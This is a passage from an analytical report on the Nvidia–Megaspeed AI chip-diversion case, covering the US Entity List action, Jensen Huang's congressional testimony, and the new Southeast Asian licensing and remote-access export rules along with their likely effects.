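One of the other six, Apex, is an Alibaba subsidiary that had agreed to pay Megaspeed billions of dollars in deposits. Many reports wrongly described it as a company related to Megaspeed. By including Apex, BIS targeted a customer and financier of Megaspeed as well as its corporate group. Alibaba said it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation.

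Anyone who wants to supply the seven companies now needs a license for every item covered by the US export regulations, not just advanced chips. BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it will likely refuse them unless the applicant gives it a reason not to. The listing does not take away the hardware Megaspeed already has. Nvidia had stopped its own sales 17 months earlier, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers, including server makers and resellers that still had Nvidia chips to sell.

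BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. The regulations also allow it to list a company that has already been involved in activity contrary to US national security, but risk is easier to establish. The listing is not a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips, although BIS may have had stronger evidence that it did not want to reveal during a criminal investigation.

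The decision came from the End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments. The committee did not have to give the companies a hearing or take public comments first. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed as of November 24.

### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. The board ruled out his return, then reinstated him less than a week later, on November 23, after President Donald Trump publicly called for it.

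Wong reported that Jensen Huang had acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence authorities suspect of having worked for Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing denies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the FBI was investigating but the Justice Department had not concluded that she was a spy (The Jerusalem Post, *US Justice Department hasn't concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*). In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang denied ever giving her sensitive or confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy.

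Nvidia's board said that it had received input from senior US officials and was confident its CEO's return posed no national security risk. The board's own investigation continues. Three people told Reuters that the Justice Department had not formally investigated him, according to a summary in Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026).

In a prepared statement to House lawmakers on December 1, Huang said that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his prepared statement to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he instead described his past belief, saying "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and added that recent media reports had raised further questions.

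In both, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That leaves open whether Nvidia should have known. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and investigators can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. Evidence of what Nvidia's compliance staff saw and which questions they chose not to ask is therefore more important than his statements.

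On December 1, Huang answered House lawmakers' questions under oath and in private for more than 11 hours. The first accounts came from politicians, who had their own reasons for what they emphasized. Meeks said Huang now agreed that "some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China", which he had previously denied. *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, focused on what he did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had done on the company and why it had stopped selling to it. The two chairmen released the full transcript on December 4, according to the committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

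Huang made a similar admission in public, telling the Senate committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He was speaking about smuggling in general and did not say that Megaspeed was responsible. His statement was still a large change from May 2025, when he said publicly that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

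In Teter's interview on December 2, lawmakers returned to his email to the Commerce agents and asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to contact the government about Megaspeed as a favor to Alice Huang. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). He conceded only that he could not rule it out. But Teter was Nvidia's own general counsel, and he also believed that Huang had withheld information from him.

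Nvidia has promised to tighten its controls. Huang told the Senate that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia has also deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

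Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked at the hearing why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators plan to question the government next, and the committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

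## Does the case support stricter licensing of Southeast Asian buyers?

Since November 19, 2026, the US government has required exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, unless the buyer is an American company. Megaspeed's history supports this stricter rule. The company kept buying chips for more than a year while the Commerce Department was investigating it, and the rules at the time did not require any official to approve the sales. It is much less clear that licensing alone would have kept the chips, or their computing power, from Chinese companies.

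### Licensing plans before October 2025

In January 2025, before Megaspeed was in the news, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have introduced country-wide licensing, which requires a license for all covered chips going to a country regardless of the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries.

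Small orders totaling up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per buyer per year were exempt, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The exemption covered about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year. One of Megaspeed's orders, for 2,248 H200 servers, was probably ten times that size.

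BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US allies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. In early July, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule for Malaysia and Thailand, but it never took effect. Later that month, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country. This requirement lets Malaysian authorities act against someone who ships a server from Johor to Shenzhen without a permit, but it doesn't cover who owns the buyer or who logs in to the server.

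Neither US plan would have stopped most of Megaspeed's buying, because the company rushed to buy before May 15, 2025, when the diffusion rule was due to apply. Either plan could have stopped the Blackwell chips that arrived that November, but those were worth $787 million, about a sixth of the $4.6 billion of hardware that Bloomberg counted.

### Who has argued from Megaspeed?

Many calls for tighter rules did not depend on Megaspeed. In May 2025, five months before the first press report on the company, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. He named Megaspeed later that year in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In December 2025, a Tom's Hardware article used Megaspeed to illustrate a "structural weakness" in export controls, their reliance on intermediaries to enforce limits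 on end use across borders and over time, but did not propose a license requirement.

The scandal may well have hastened the release of the November 2026 rule, but the Commerce Department was already preparing the rule before the scandal broke. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

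The rule's summary says only that five countries, the four in Southeast Asia plus Brazil, "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and does not mention Megaspeed. Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, did not name the company in his opening statement at the December 3 hearing either. He cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said that if chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, agreed that the Chinese military should not have American AI technology, but blamed Nvidia and the Trump administration.

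### What would each remedy have caught?

The proposals address different problems. The table compares them against the three possibilities in the Megaspeed case.

| Remedy | Chips sent to China | Buyer controlled from China | Remote rental to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-wide licensing | Could block a suspicious order, but not a later move | Yes, if reviewers look beyond the registry | Only if the license restricts customers |
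| Ownership and funding checks | Little | Yes, the most direct remedy | Might reveal a customer that pays in advance |
| Entity List or "is informed" letter | Stops new supplies | Stops new supplies | Stops new supplies |
| Remote-access rule | Little | Some, through required ownership checks | Yes, above a threshold |
| Chip location checks | Yes, soon after the move | No | No |
| More inspectors | Some, if they have serial numbers | Little | Little |

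Under country-wide licensing, an order from an apparently Singaporean company has needed BIS approval since November 2026. Before then, it went ahead unless BIS stepped in. The new rule would have made a large difference with Megaspeed, because Commerce had suspicions from 2024 but did not block the sales. An official reviewing Megaspeed's orders in early 2025 would have seen that a company with $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 was buying billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and could have asked where the money came from. BIS could also have required serial numbers and regular inspections as conditions of a license.

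But the reviewer would have started from the same documents as everyone else, which showed a Singaporean owner and accounts that the auditors had not objected to. A license also does not physically stop anyone from moving a server after it arrives.

**Ownership and funding checks** could have worked earliest, because Nvidia could have made them before it appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023. Nvidia did look into the shareholders at some point, but a front would have passed that test. Asking who was paying would have been more useful, at least from March 2025, when Megaspeed's records list $3.6 billion in deposits from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Those deposits would have been a good reason to stop and investigate before the spring buying rush, though not proof of Chinese control.

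Commerce could have used an "is informed" letter from the start. A letter from BIS after the September 2024 inspection, which found Nvidia products still in boxes, would have come after about $1 billion of deliveries to Malaysia but before most of Megaspeed's purchases. Such a letter applies only to the company that receives it, so BIS would also have needed to write to Aivres, the server maker that supplied most of the machines. An Entity List listing applies to every supplier, but it is public and therefore alerts the company under suspicion.

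Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, an export control specialist, as saying that Megaspeed's listing "has ZERO effect!" because BIS left out a key provision. Shilov (2026) also saw a possible gap, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. "Zero" is probably too strong, since BIS will now review any license application for Megaspeed with a presumption of denial. But the listing added less than it would have a year earlier, because advanced chips had begun to need a license for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand four days before BIS filed it.

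More inspectors would help only if they knew what to look for. In 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary there in an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found unused server racks with no GPUs, which suggests that the chips were never installed there, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. To trace where the chips went, inspectors would need a complete list of serial numbers, but the sales count that Nvidia gave US officials was 50,000 chips too low.

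Chip location checks address that problem more directly. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of it. A reply that fast would rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, but a slow reply could just mean a congested network.

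Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence technology will help detect smuggling. A location service that the company unveiled in December 2025 used this kind of delay measurement, but customers could choose whether to install it. An optional service is unlikely to catch smugglers, who would not install it. A mandatory one would at least identify chips that stopped responding, although it could not distinguish a chip stored in a Malaysian warehouse from one disconnected in China. Nvidia's staff did not see tens of thousands of Blackwells, and regular location checks would have quickly narrowed the search for them to the machines that did not respond. The checks would not have shown who owned Megaspeed or who rented its machines.

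### How does the remote-access rule work?

Remote rental is the possibility with the strongest evidence. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations and reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exemption. It contains the country-wide license requirement and a separate control on data centers worldwide. Under the second, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent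 is in one of those places. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, or a few hundred of the more powerful Blackwells. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of data centers that operators have linked to work as one.

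Alibaba's agreements with Megaspeed are far above the threshold. In March 2025, Apex paid or agreed to pay a deposit for 440 Blackwell systems. If each system was a cabinet of 72 chips, Apex was reserving about 31,700 chips. Even if each chip had only the H100's lower rating, the total would be more than 40 times the threshold.

The rule also covers changes after delivery. If an operator imports chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license at that point. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions".

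Apex, one of Megaspeed's business partners, is based in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is Chinese, so the rule covers its computing agreements, some of which run to March 2028. BIS has put both Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List, which makes a license to continue unlikely. Aivres and other suppliers now have to find out who will use a data center, as well as who owns it. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that other operators in the region will also need to check their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

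If this rule had been in force in March 2025, it would have required a license for the Alibaba business before most of the hardware arrived. It would not have detected a server leaving Johor for China. A Chinese company could also try to stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centers, or conceal its role by using a customer with a Singaporean owner. The supplier's duty depends on its "knowledge", so enforcement would again depend on how carefully companies checked their customers.

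The rule also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements. Megaspeed's past rentals may therefore not be completely safe from penalties, but BIS would have trouble punishing a company for relying on the agency's two earlier opinions.

### What would stricter licensing cost?

Honest buyers will have to wait for licenses under the country-wide requirement, which exempts competitors with US headquarters or a US parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Garekar describes the result as a two-tier system in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. She writes that the crackdown "could snuff out the region's data centre boom".

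That is possible, but how much damage the rule does will depend on how fast BIS processes applications. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export license applications were stuck at the agency, which is reason to worry. Making sales wait for approval would have held up Megaspeed's orders, but it will also hold up everyone else's.

Governments in the region have responded carefully. Singapore said it was talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies" with US authorities. Its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, confirmed the talks (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). Indonesia is reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, was the most receptive, saying, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods". Malaysia has focused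 on its own enforcement and is checking with customs officials whether anyone has re-exported chips, Ang reported.

Southeast Asian governments have a reason to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tougher export controls. In CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026), regional analysts said the case could leave Singapore less room in the chip business and slow things down for companies there.

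The large share of revenue that Nvidia attributes to Singapore is poor evidence that the city is a smuggling hub. Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 put that share at 18%, or about $23.7 billion, based on where customers were billed. Nvidia said that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its revenue, because companies centralize invoicing there and have the products delivered elsewhere.

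Megaspeed was a Singaporean buyer whose known chips went mostly to Malaysia and Indonesia. A license requirement for shipments to Singapore alone would have missed much of its business. If the aim is to prevent a similar case, the requirement for Malaysia is more important.

Jensen Huang argued against tighter controls in a December 1 statement to House lawmakers, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In May 2025 he had called US chip controls a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own products. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but Tom's Hardware also warned that aggressive controls push Chinese companies to speed up their own chip development.

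There is a similar risk that customers in Southeast Asia will buy from Huawei if they cannot get Nvidia's chips. Huawei's software was still behind Nvidia's in late 2025, so a delay of a few weeks would probably not persuade many to switch, but frequent refusals or delays of many months might.

US policy is also inconsistent. The government now allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to vetted customers in China, case by case, and Megaspeed's internal records include a $547 million order for servers with the same chip. This weakens the argument for treating every H200 in Malaysia as a serious danger, though it does not excuse anyone who smuggled one.

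### Did officials need more power?

The activist group Public Citizen blames the Commerce Department in its *TIMELINE*, subtitled "How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal". House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

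This criticism is largely right about Megaspeed. Commerce could have used "is informed" letters to stop Megaspeed's main suppliers without delaying other buyers in the region. Even the new rule reflects limited confidence in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), since the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

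But stricter licensing may still be necessary. The existing powers failed because someone had to decide to use them, and for a long time nobody did. Country-wide licensing guards against that kind of failure, though it burdens every buyer. It is a much weaker safeguard if the same officials approve applications without checking them, or if political appointees overrule the staff. The remote-access control is easier to justify because officials did lack a clear rule on that point.

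### The defense bill

Congress may add further controls through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defense policy. In July 2026, months before the scandal, lawmakers moved to include three China-focused export control measures, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

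Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott first backed the chip measures on December 3, the day Jensen Huang testified before his committee. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), congressional leaders had needed only Scott's approval to attach three export control bills to the defense bill, and they expected to release the full package within days. Both chambers would still have to pass it and President Trump sign it.

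The main chip measure is the AI Overwatch Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, with no option of licensing them. But a company like Megaspeed orders chips for Malaysia, so BIS would still have to decide whether to believe that the chips are meant for use there.
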